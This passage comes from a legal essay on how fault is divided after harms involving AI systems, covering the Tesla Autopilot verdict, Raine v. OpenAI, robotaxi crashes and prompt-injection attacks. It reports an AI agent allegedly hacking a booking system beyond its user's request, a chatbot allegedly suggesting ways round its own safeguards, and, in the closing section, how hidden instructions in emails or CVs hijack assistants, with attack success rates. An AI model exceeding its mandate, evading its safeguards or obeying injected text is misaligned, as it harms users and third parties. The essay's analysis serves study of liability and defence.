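| Total | $129 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

The victims cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million share of the damages from Tesla. The amount he paid is confidential. Most private drivers could not pay anything close to $86.4 million, so a user's misuse can greatly reduce what a victim collects, even when the victim did nothing wrong.

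The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla alone owes those, and they brought the total to about $243 million. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

McGee's share of the fault may also affect the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to multiply. Using the full $129 million gives a cap of $387 million, which is more than the award. Using only Tesla's $42.57 million share gives a cap of $127.7 million, which would cut the award by about $72 million.

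Bloom used the larger figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues for the smaller one with an extreme example. A company 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation, but on Bloom's reading could face $3 million in punitive damages. The brief also cites a 2023 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a tobacco company's punitive damages with its reduced share of the loss. That makes the cap one of Tesla's better points on appeal. There is also an argument for the larger figure, since the whole harm arguably measures the danger of the company's conduct better than the share left after subtracting someone else's fault.

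### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

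Tesla's supporters, including the Chamber, filed several briefs on 9 July. The victims had said the Model S needed driver-monitoring cameras and a lock on where its features worked because it had Autopilot, and nobody claims that every 2019 car needed them. The Chamber's main complaint is that a carmaker could therefore reduce its exposure to liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even if the feature prevents more crashes than it causes. The Chamber also warns of hindsight, because jurors in 2025 judged a 2019 design after some of the missing features had become familiar.

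The hindsight point is fair, and under Florida law jurors are already supposed to judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built it. The incentive argument is weaker than it looks, because a feature that takes over part of the driving can change how drivers behave, and it is reasonable to ask for safeguards that a plain car does not need. A competitor was already selling a car with one of these safeguards, which restricted the system to suitable roads. Tesla would have a stronger case if the verdict rested only on the failure to brake for the Tahoe, because its evidence that no 2019 car could have done so is fairly strong. Tesla says that a flaw in any one of the victims' theories would entitle it to a new trial, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted.

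The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that courts should not punish a manufacturer that met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than someone else. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed, or at least the punitive award reduced, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

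The victims argued in the trial court that carmakers have a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness. On that view, McGee's fault should be counted as a percentage of the total, as the jury did. The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, still accepts that responsibility was shared. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports his view that the case is an indictment of how Tesla deployed its system, not of autonomous vehicles in general.

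An appeals court could agree with Tesla about the punitive damages and leave the 67/33 split of fault unchanged. The split probably matters more to other developers, because nearly all of them have careless users and most will never face a punitive award.

### When the maker invites the reliance

Before the verdict, Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, made the general argument in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024). Carmakers have worked hard to persuade the public to trust their automation, and when that trust is misplaced, drivers cannot always take back control in time. She concludes that because the person and the machine share the driving, the manufacturer should share the liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault.

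The carmakers reply that they sold the system on the stated condition that drivers supervise it, and that a driver who stops supervising has broken the one rule that makes it safe. The Society of Automotive Engineers' classification supports them, since it leaves the driver of a car like McGee's responsible for watching the road and deciding when to use which features. McGee also knew that the system required supervision.

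The evidence that Tesla invited over-reliance is mixed. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that within a year or so human intervention would make driving less safe. An earlier Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. But McGee did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Most drivers therefore understood the name correctly, but a carmaker with many customers should still expect a lot of them to misunderstand it.

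Federal investigators' findings are more persuasive, because they do not depend on anyone believing an advertisement. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of checking that drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond to the report, although it says that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations. NHTSA itself went on to conclude that Autopilot combined a high degree of control over the car with weak checks on the driver. A driver can know that he is supposed to watch the road and still stop paying attention after months in which nothing has gone wrong.

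This is why a stated condition of use does not settle how fault should be divided. The condition is good evidence of what the user should have done, and the Miami jury seems to have taken it seriously, since it assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault. But it is much weaker evidence of what the maker should have done once it could see users ignoring the condition.

Courts may also accept the condition too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where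 operators had limited control over the automation or limited understanding of what it was doing.

McGee is a fairly poor example of the idea because he was speeding, had overridden part of the system himself, and could have stopped if he had just looked up. Even a jury with no bias towards blaming people might have given him most of the fault. The idea fits better when a system hands back control with only a second or two left to react. If McGee had been watching the road at the proper speed and Autopilot had swerved 1.65 seconds before an impact, he would have had the same formal duty to supervise but little chance of carrying it out. Experiments are needed to find out how jurors in general divide blame between people and machines, since one verdict can't show this.

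### The British rule

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids some of the argument over fault, though only for cars that need no supervision. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the manufacturer. An injured bystander does not have to prove a defect or wait for anyone to divide the fault between user and manufacturer.

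Section 3 covers injured people who were at fault themselves. It reduces the insurer's liability by as much as the ordinary law of contributory negligence would. Since 1945 that law has worked in Britain much like American comparative negligence. The section also provides that the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car begin driving itself when that was not appropriate.

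The insurer owes nothing to the person who switched on the self-driving mode only if the accident was "wholly" due to that bad decision. Suppose someone switches it on in fog that the system cannot handle, and breaks an arm when the car drives into a wall. If the fog fully explains the crash, the insurer pays that person nothing. If faulty software also contributed, the person recovers a reduced sum. A pedestrian hurt in the same crash would recover in full either way.

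The Act would not have helped Benavides's family or Angulo. It treats a vehicle as driving itself only when nobody needs to monitor it, so it would not cover Autopilot as McGee used it. A British court would have had to apply the ordinary law of negligence and product liability, and the parties would still have argued over who was supposed to be watching.

### Terms of use and chatbots

Chatbot companies also set conditions of use, mostly in documents that few people read. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him harmful information over months of conversation, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

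OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. In its answer that November, it pleaded that any harm was due, wholly or partly, to Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorized and unforeseeable use. It pointed to terms that required parental permission for users under 18, prohibited using the service for self-harm, and forbade bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Pleading both "wholly" and "partly" allowed OpenAI to argue that misuse defeated the claim or, failing that, reduced the damages, as Kirk Daly's unfastened seat belt could reduce his family's.

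*Raine* is one of many such lawsuits. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system.

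As a contract, terms of use may limit what a user can claim, but they cannot change the standard of care that negligence law sets for the user. At most, they are evidence that the user had notice of a danger, like the Tesla owner's manual. A user who never read them had no such notice. The terms can also hurt the company, because a clause that prohibits using a chatbot for self-harm suggests that the company expected some people to try.

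The defence is weaker still against a minor. American courts generally judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and minors can usually back out of contracts. A defendant would also find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a 16-year-old using a popular chatbot without asking a parent.

A person in crisis is a more difficult case. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, which would favor OpenAI, but they recognize exceptions, especially where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let hospital staff blame a patient who had jumped from a window after an overdose, because protecting her from herself was part of their job. A chatbot company will say that, unlike a hospital, it does not take anyone into its care. But it receives every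 message and may have software that detects the danger. If a court decides that this creates a duty to respond, it would make little sense to let the company blame its failure on the user's self-destructive behavior.

Terms of use can still affect how fault is divided. An adult who lies about their situation to get past a safeguard reduces the company's chance to help, and a jury could reasonably assign that person a share of the fault. Raine's family say that ChatGPT suggested how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, the breach of terms looks more like McGee's trick of shifting into park and back into drive, a workaround the product left open.

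### An agent that does more than the user asked

Sometimes an AI system fails without any misuse by the user. In an Australian incident reported in August 2026, a man asked his AI agent, a system that can act on websites and accounts for him, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class, according to Axios.

The loss was tiny, but the case is almost the reverse of McGee's. The user had asked for something ordinary and might have expected the agent to join a waiting list or watch for a cancellation. Leaving an agent unsupervised is not obviously careless either, because people use agents largely to avoid having to supervise a task themselves. A developer who wanted to blame him would need to show something more, such as that he ignored a warning or granted a permission without good reason.

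Even in California, where neither the developer nor the user could blame the agent's autonomy, the person who lost the place might have trouble showing which of them had been careless. The user's share of the fault would depend on what he asked for. "Get me into the class" is innocent, but "get me in whatever it takes" might be careless if he knew what the agent could do. Someone who asked it to break into the booking system would be an attacker, not a careless user.

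## Violations by strangers and the developer's remaining responsibility

A speeding driver or a jaywalker hasn't agreed to an AV developer's terms of use or read its manual, so the developer cannot accuse them of breaking its conditions, as Tesla could with McGee. The developer can still argue that it owes nothing because the stranger's carelessness was a superseding cause. If a court decides that careless strangers are among the risks the developer had to allow for, the developer may owe a share of the loss.

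### When a stranger's carelessness ends liability

Older American courts tended to blame whoever acted last. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a train driver who neglects to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless motorist then bumps someone else's stopped car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. Under the old approach, the railway owed nothing even if the horn would have alerted the victim in time, because the motorist's carelessness superseded the train driver's.

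The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm is an influential summary of American law, though it binds no court. Under section 34, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes it possible. Trains sound their horns partly because people near crossings are careless, so if a train failed to sound its horn and hit a careless motorist, the railway and the motorist would both be liable, and a jury would divide the loss between them.

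The same reasoning applies to an AV that stops in its lane for no clear reason. Stopping there is dangerous mainly because the driver behind may be going too fast or following too closely. The developer can hardly call that driver's speed a superseding cause when it is one of the main reasons not to stop.

A stranger's act ends the developer's liability only if it falls well outside those risks. In another of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples, a defective car stalls on railway tracks, and a train driver with plenty of time to stop runs it over out of malice. Under section 34, the carmaker is not liable because the driver's act was as unpredictable as a sinkhole opening under the car. Ordinary bad driving will rarely meet that test. The older Second Restatement would probably lead to the same answer. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, that Restatement kept the term "superseding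 cause" but did not apply it to negligent acts that were a foreseeable result of the defendant's own negligence.

Developers might also argue that the AI system's own behavior was a superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a Texas Law Review article, mentions a suggestion that a learning system's behavior could be unpredictable enough to qualify. California now bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and the argument may not succeed elsewhere. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, imagine an AV that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for a green signal. They expect a jury would make the company pay anyway, for deploying a product it knew might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated.

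### The last clear chance

The old rules made an exception, from the 1842 English case *Davies v. Mann*, for some victims who had put themselves or their property in danger. The owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and left it on a public road. A wagon came along at a "smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses, and killed it. Even if the owner was wrong to leave the donkey there, he won because the driver could have avoided it with ordinary care. One judge pointed out that otherwise a man could justify driving over someone asleep in the road.

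This exception became the doctrine of last clear chance. Once courts could divide a loss by percentages, careless victims no longer needed it, and keeping it would have let them recover their full loss. The Supreme Court of California therefore made it part of the general comparison of fault in *Li*. A jury can still assign a larger percentage of fault to whoever had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. In the few places that kept contributory negligence, such as Virginia, the doctrine can still decide the whole case.

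The idea may also still apply in extreme cases. *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002), a UCLA Law Review article, considers someone who owes the victim a duty of care, can plainly see that another person's earlier negligence is about to cause harm, and does nothing. It may make sense to hold the person who did nothing solely liable. An AV's logs could make such a claim easier to prove, since they record what the car detected and when.

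Elaine Herzberg's death closely parallels *Davies v. Mann*. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was jaywalking across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her. The car had lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark. Marchant and Bazzi report that it detected her six seconds before the crash, in time to stop. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the human operator was watching a television show on her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

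A jury might well have assigned Herzberg a share of the fault, but her jaywalking was clearly not a superseding cause. Pedestrians often cross in the wrong place, which is partly why a test car needs working brakes and an attentive operator. Under Arizona's pure comparative negligence rule, her share would have reduced her family's claim but not barred it.

### Why developers may pay for crashes they did not start

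Marchant and Bazzi, who work in law and computer science at Arizona State University, use Herzberg's death to introduce a broader argument:

1. An AV can detect danger and react to it better than a human driver can.
2. A party that can avoid harm at reasonable cost should do so, even if someone else created the danger.
3. After almost any crash, an expert can describe a better system that would have avoided it.
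4. Developers may therefore be liable even for crashes that someone else caused.

This is a prediction about courts and juries, and Marchant and Bazzi worry that it could keep safer cars off the road. It has some basis in existing law. Carmakers already have a duty to design cars that limit injuries in a collision, whoever causes it, and Marchant and Bazzi liken this to a duty to avoid the collision altogether.

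The claim that AVs detect and react better is only partly true, because fast reactions don't guarantee good judgment. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon emeritus professor who works on AV safety, points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. AVs also make mistakes that few attentive people would make, such as the Waymo that stopped just past a freeway ramp. A claimant would have to show that the system involved could have done better in that specific crash.

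The duty to avoid harm that others threaten to cause is more controversial. Goldberg and Zipursky object that courts generally do not require people to stop third parties from injuring someone. An Illinois court, for example, refused to hold the cosigner of a car loan liable for the driver's carelessness, even assuming the cosigner knew the driver was careless. Section 37 of the Restatement confines this no-duty rule to people who did nothing to create the risk. Goldberg and Zipursky think this limit changes the law instead of summarizing it.

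Their objection is a weak defense for a developer whose car ran someone over or blocked a freeway, since the car itself was part of the danger. It is much stronger when a robotaxi is waiting at a red light and another car hits it at speed. Anyone who says the robotaxi should have noticed the other car coming and moved out of the way is asking the developer to rescue people from a danger it did not create.

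The third premise, that an expert can always find a missing safeguard, is probably true, but it relies heavily on hindsight. Engineers must choose among an almost unlimited number of possible improvements before a crash, while the expert only has to look for one afterwards. Marchant and Bazzi make this point themselves, and warn that the missing improvement will often look like a few lines of code that would have cost almost nothing. But the company also has to find out how the change affects every other situation, and that may cost more than writing the code. For example, a car that brakes harder for one hazard may get hit from behind more often.

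Courts limit hindsight to some extent, and Florida is among the jurisdictions that judge a design by the state of the art at the time. One court remarked that a bicycle is not defective just because some other bicycles have a light or a bell. Analyzing an AV's data is also expensive, so a claimant with a minor injury may never obtain an expert's report.

*Nilsson v. General Motors* seems to fit the prediction well. In December 2017, a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt from GM's Cruise unit began changing lanes to the left in San Francisco, then abandoned the change and returned to the center lane. Oscar Nilsson, approaching from behind on a motorcycle and straddling the two right-most lanes, crashed into it. The police blamed him alone in their report. He sued anyway, and GM settled for an undisclosed sum that his lawyer said satisfied him. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken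 the case if the Bolt had been an ordinary car. They may be right, but GM could have had good reasons to settle even a weak claim, including avoiding bad publicity. The claim may also have been stronger than the police report suggests, because a driver who abandons a lane change should check that the original lane is still clear.

Marchant and Lindor (2012) explain in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* how carmakers could pay more often even if there are fewer crashes. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, drivers were the main cause of 5,096 and vehicle problems of 130, or about 2%. Without a driver to blame, the maker becomes the obvious defendant. If carmakers paid only for crashes caused by vehicle problems, at that rate they would pay for about 24 of every 1,000 crashes by human drivers. If autonomous vehicles had only 200 crashes over the same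 distance but their makers paid for half of them, the makers would pay 100 times.

So far, claimants do not seem to routinely blame AVs for other people's mistakes. Waymo's injury claim rate is even further below the human rate than its injury crash rate is, which would be unlikely if they did. However, a few large jury verdicts could change the total cost, and the claims data contain little information about those.

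### Three yardsticks for avoidability

Whether an AV could have avoided a crash depends partly on what we compare it with. The least demanding comparison is with an ordinary driver, the benchmark in Waymo's crash statistics. The argument for it is that a stricter standard might delay cars that are already safer than the people they would replace. But negligence law does not excuse human drivers just because they are no worse than average, and it would be odd to excuse a company for that reason.

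Britain has chosen a higher standard for allowing AVs on its roads. A section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that is not yet in force requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that set the standard at the level of such drivers, not above it. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one, that a draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same wording, and that a stricter rule would delay the safety benefits. Comments closed on 9 September, according to the press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

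Under the draft principles, AVs should predict hazards as well as detect and respond to them. This matters for violations by strangers, because a careful driver allows for other people's mistakes before they happen. The principles govern permission to use the roads, and a court dividing a loss would not have to follow them, but they are close to the standard that negligence law already applies to human drivers.

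The strictest standard compares an AV with the best one available. Marchant and Bazzi think courts will compare AVs with other AVs, because courts have rejected comparisons between different kinds of product. One court, for example, would not let Honda defend its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. That precedent may not apply here, since a robotaxi does the same job as a taxi with a human driver. Comparing an AV with its competitors would also always clear the best one on the road. Most states' test for a design defect avoids this problem because it requires a reasonable alternative design, which need not be the best one or already on sale.

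Herzberg's case is fairly clear by these yardsticks. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too, but the Tempe police concluded that the operator could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. If the police were right, Uber's car performed worse than a careful driver would have, and perhaps worse than an ordinary one. It certainly performed worse than the best machine available, because Uber could have used the same car with automatic braking switched on.

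*Nilsson* is harder to judge. Many ordinary drivers change their minds halfway through a lane change. A careful driver would have looked for a motorcycle before moving back, and a good AV should have been tracking one already. Without the Bolt's data, no one can say whether Nilsson appeared early enough for either to avoid him.

### The child in Santa Monica

The three yardsticks diverge most in the case of a child hit by a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. At about 8:30 a.m., five cars were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo,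 which was empty and traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

Waymo's defence rests on how fast the car reacted. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car did better than an ordinary driver would have done approaching at the same speed.

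In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) replies that the model only measures what happens after the child becomes visible. He argues that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because a child running out between cars at school drop-off is predictable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

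A rough calculation supports Koopman. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can slow from 17 mph to 6 in a given distance could stop in that distance from just under 16 mph. At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming that she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. A human driver reacts later, so would have had to be going more slowly to stop in time. Waymo's quick reactions count in its favor because they made the injury less severe, but they also count against it because they meant that slowing down by only 2 mph would probably have prevented the collision.

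The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the crash site. Santa Monica Next, a local news site, infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the Waymo was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, because at 17 mph it would have covered those 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But it had recently turned left from a stop sign and might still have been accelerating, and the NTSB has not published its speed inside the 15-mph zone. Either way, the Waymo was well under the 25-mph limit when it hit her, so the case against it depends on whether that limit was a safe speed at that moment.

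*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from Changing Lanes, a newsletter that supports self-driving cars, describes the problems with holding AVs to a careful driver's standard. People may define reasonable caution only after a crash, in which case no AV could ever be cleared. Companies might avoid complicated streets altogether, and a stricter standard could leave more of the driving to drunk or tired humans. *Better Than Whom?* nonetheless accepts that hindsight is not much of an excuse here, because the school, the crossing guard and the children were all obvious beforehand. It proposes fixed rules for such places and an explicit commitment from regulators that a bad outcome elsewhere does not automatically imply fault. Fixed rules for school zones seem sensible, though the 40 feet in this case show how much could depend on where the zone ends.

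NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation aims to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. That question is closer to Koopman's standard than to Waymo's. The NTSB was still investigating in September, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

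### Two injuries in the Cruise case

Sometimes a stranger causes the first injury and an AV makes it worse. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that she survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators also fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about what had happened.

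Cruise could not have prevented the first impact, and it is not clear that any car could have stopped before the pedestrian went under it. But the robotaxi could have avoided dragging her. According to Bloomberg, a human driver would probably have stayed put, so the robotaxi fell short of an ordinary driver as well as a careful one.

The hit-and-run driver might still owe part of the loss from the dragging. Knocking someone into traffic creates an obvious risk that another vehicle will injure them further, and American courts generally hold the original wrongdoer liable for foreseeable aggravation of an injury. Suppose her losses had been $100,000, of which $60,000 came from the first impact and $40,000 from the dragging. To keep the figures simple, suppose also that going under the robotaxi added nothing. If a jury gave the driver 25% of the fault for the dragging and Cruise 75%, and each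 paid only their own share, the result would be:

| | Loss | Driver owes | Cruise owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impact | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Dragging | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

If the jury instead applied the same 75% to the whole loss, Cruise would owe $75,000, including $45,000 for an impact it did not cause. But doctors may not be able to tell which event caused which injury, and a court may then have to treat the injuries as one loss and divide it by fault alone.

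Software that kept the car still after a collision would not have fully solved Cruise's problem, because a stopped car can pin someone. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

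## Deliberate attackers and prompt injection

Speeding drivers, jaywalkers and inattentive Tesla owners don't mean to hurt anyone, but an attacker does, or at least knowingly does something wrong. When the Supreme Court of California adopted comparative negligence in *Li*, it left open how to treat deliberate wrongdoing. American states have since disagreed about whether a jury may weigh one person's intent against another's carelessness.

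Attackers reach AI systems by two main routes. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the system's safeguards and makes it help harm other people, for example by writing messages for a fraud. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the user asks the system to read. These instructions make the system act against its own user, who may not notice until the harm is done.

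### Why a model follows hidden instructions

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and assistants, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an incoming email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts what should come next. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from other text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a system that screens job applications. If a CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it, the model may treat that text as an instruction.

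David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, so it never runs the data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, so David C thinks developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely. They can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

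The newsletter secureagentics reports that the AI laboratories have also described the weakness to prompt injection as possibly permanent. If that is right, no one can honestly promise that attacks will never succeed, though their success rate could still become very low.

### How often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on what the system is doing. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

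Those figures also show that some setups are much harder to attack than others. Even without safeguards, about a fifth of the attacks were still failing after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts.

Later models resist attacks better. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tests, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result to date on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of hidden instructions.

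These are a company's reports about its own products, although outsiders built some of the tests. Even a very low rate can lead to harm, because an attacker can easily send the same email to thousands of people. If the 0.41% rate for coding also applied to email, which it might not, a message sent to 10,000 assistants would take over about 41 of them.

### Carelessness against intent

A jury can compare two careless drivers by asking how far each fell short of reasonable care, but that test doesn't usefully apply to a thief, who acts on purpose. If jurors have to compare a thief with a careless company, they may well assign the thief nearly all the fault. The victim then collects very little, because thieves are hard to find and seldom have money.

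This happened in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). The owner of a motel near Indianapolis hired Joseph Pryor as a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record, and gave him a master keycard. Pryor, a convicted felon with a warrant out for him, left after two days. The owner neither took the card back nor deactivated it. About a month after he was hired, Pryor robbed and murdered a guest, James Santelli, in his room. The jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli, so the owner owed Santelli's estate $41,400.

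The American Law Institute addressed this problem in 2000 in section 14 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability. Under section 14, someone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also jointly and severally liable for the wrongdoer's share. That rule would have made the motel owner liable for 99% of the loss, or $2,049,300.

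Indiana's Court of Appeals had adopted section 14 in the same case, reasoning that the owner's fault was failing to prevent a foreseeable crime. Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2012) reproduces that part of its opinion. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the state legislature had expressly included intentional acts in its definition of fault and had abolished joint and several liability. Indiana also does not let a defendant recover another wrongdoer's share from that wrongdoer, so the owner would have had no claim against Pryor.

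Even so, Santelli's estate got a new trial on the percentages. The trial judge had found the 97/2 split against the weight of the evidence, and the Supreme Court agreed that he could order the retrial. It added that a jury may assign more fault to a careless landowner than to a criminal, since the crime might have been impossible without the carelessness. A victim's protection in Indiana therefore depends on jurors giving weight to that point.

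The best argument for section 14 concerns incentives. Without it, a business may owe less when it fails to prevent a worse crime. A motel owner who lets in a pickpocket could easily be assigned a larger percentage of the fault than one who lets in a murderer. Insurance is another reason for section 14. A business can insure against claims of poor security (masson.us' *Ind Supreme Court Overturns Ind Ct App on Very Duty Case*), but ordinary liability policies mostly exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

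On the other hand, it seems harsh to make an owner pay 99% of a loss after a jury has found them 2% at fault. This objection is strong if the 2% accurately measures the owner's responsibility, but weaker if the figure is so low only because jurors were comparing the owner with a murderer.

### Courts on each side

Some states reach much the same result as section 14 by refusing to compare intent with carelessness. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) describes a Nebraska case in which Teena Brandon reported a rape to a county sheriff's department. The department made no effort to arrest the two rapists, and they murdered Brandon within the week. The trial judge assigned 85% of the $80,000 non-economic loss to the killers, which left the county owing about $17,000. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that division because state law did not allow a careless defendant to reduce its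 liability by comparing its carelessness with the killers' intent.

Bublick found that courts in 22 states had recently considered the question. Fourteen allowed the comparison in at least some cases and eight did not. The wording of the state statute often decided the matter, but not always predictably. Arizona's highest court thought the plain meaning of "fault" in its statute included intentional wrongs, while Washington's found that the plain meaning of a fairly similar statute excluded them.

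Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) lists Kansas, Florida and Tennessee among the states that do not let a careless defendant shift liability to a criminal it should have guarded against. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota compare the fault of the two and make each liable only for its own share. The Utah Supreme Court's *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015) also allowed this comparison, by three votes to two. In that case, a care provider had hired a man without properly checking his past, and he sexually assaulted a child. The court held that the provider could ask the jury to assign the man a share of the fault.

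In Florida, a manufacturer's share of liability can depend on whether the rule-breaker was careless or acted deliberately. The jury in *Benavides* could reduce Tesla's liability by two-thirds because George McGee was careless. If a criminal had taken control of the car through a security flaw that Tesla should have fixed, Florida's older rule would not have let Tesla subtract the criminal's share. Florida's legislature changed that rule in 2023 for crimes on business premises, but not for crimes in general. In Europe, a third party's act generally does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim.

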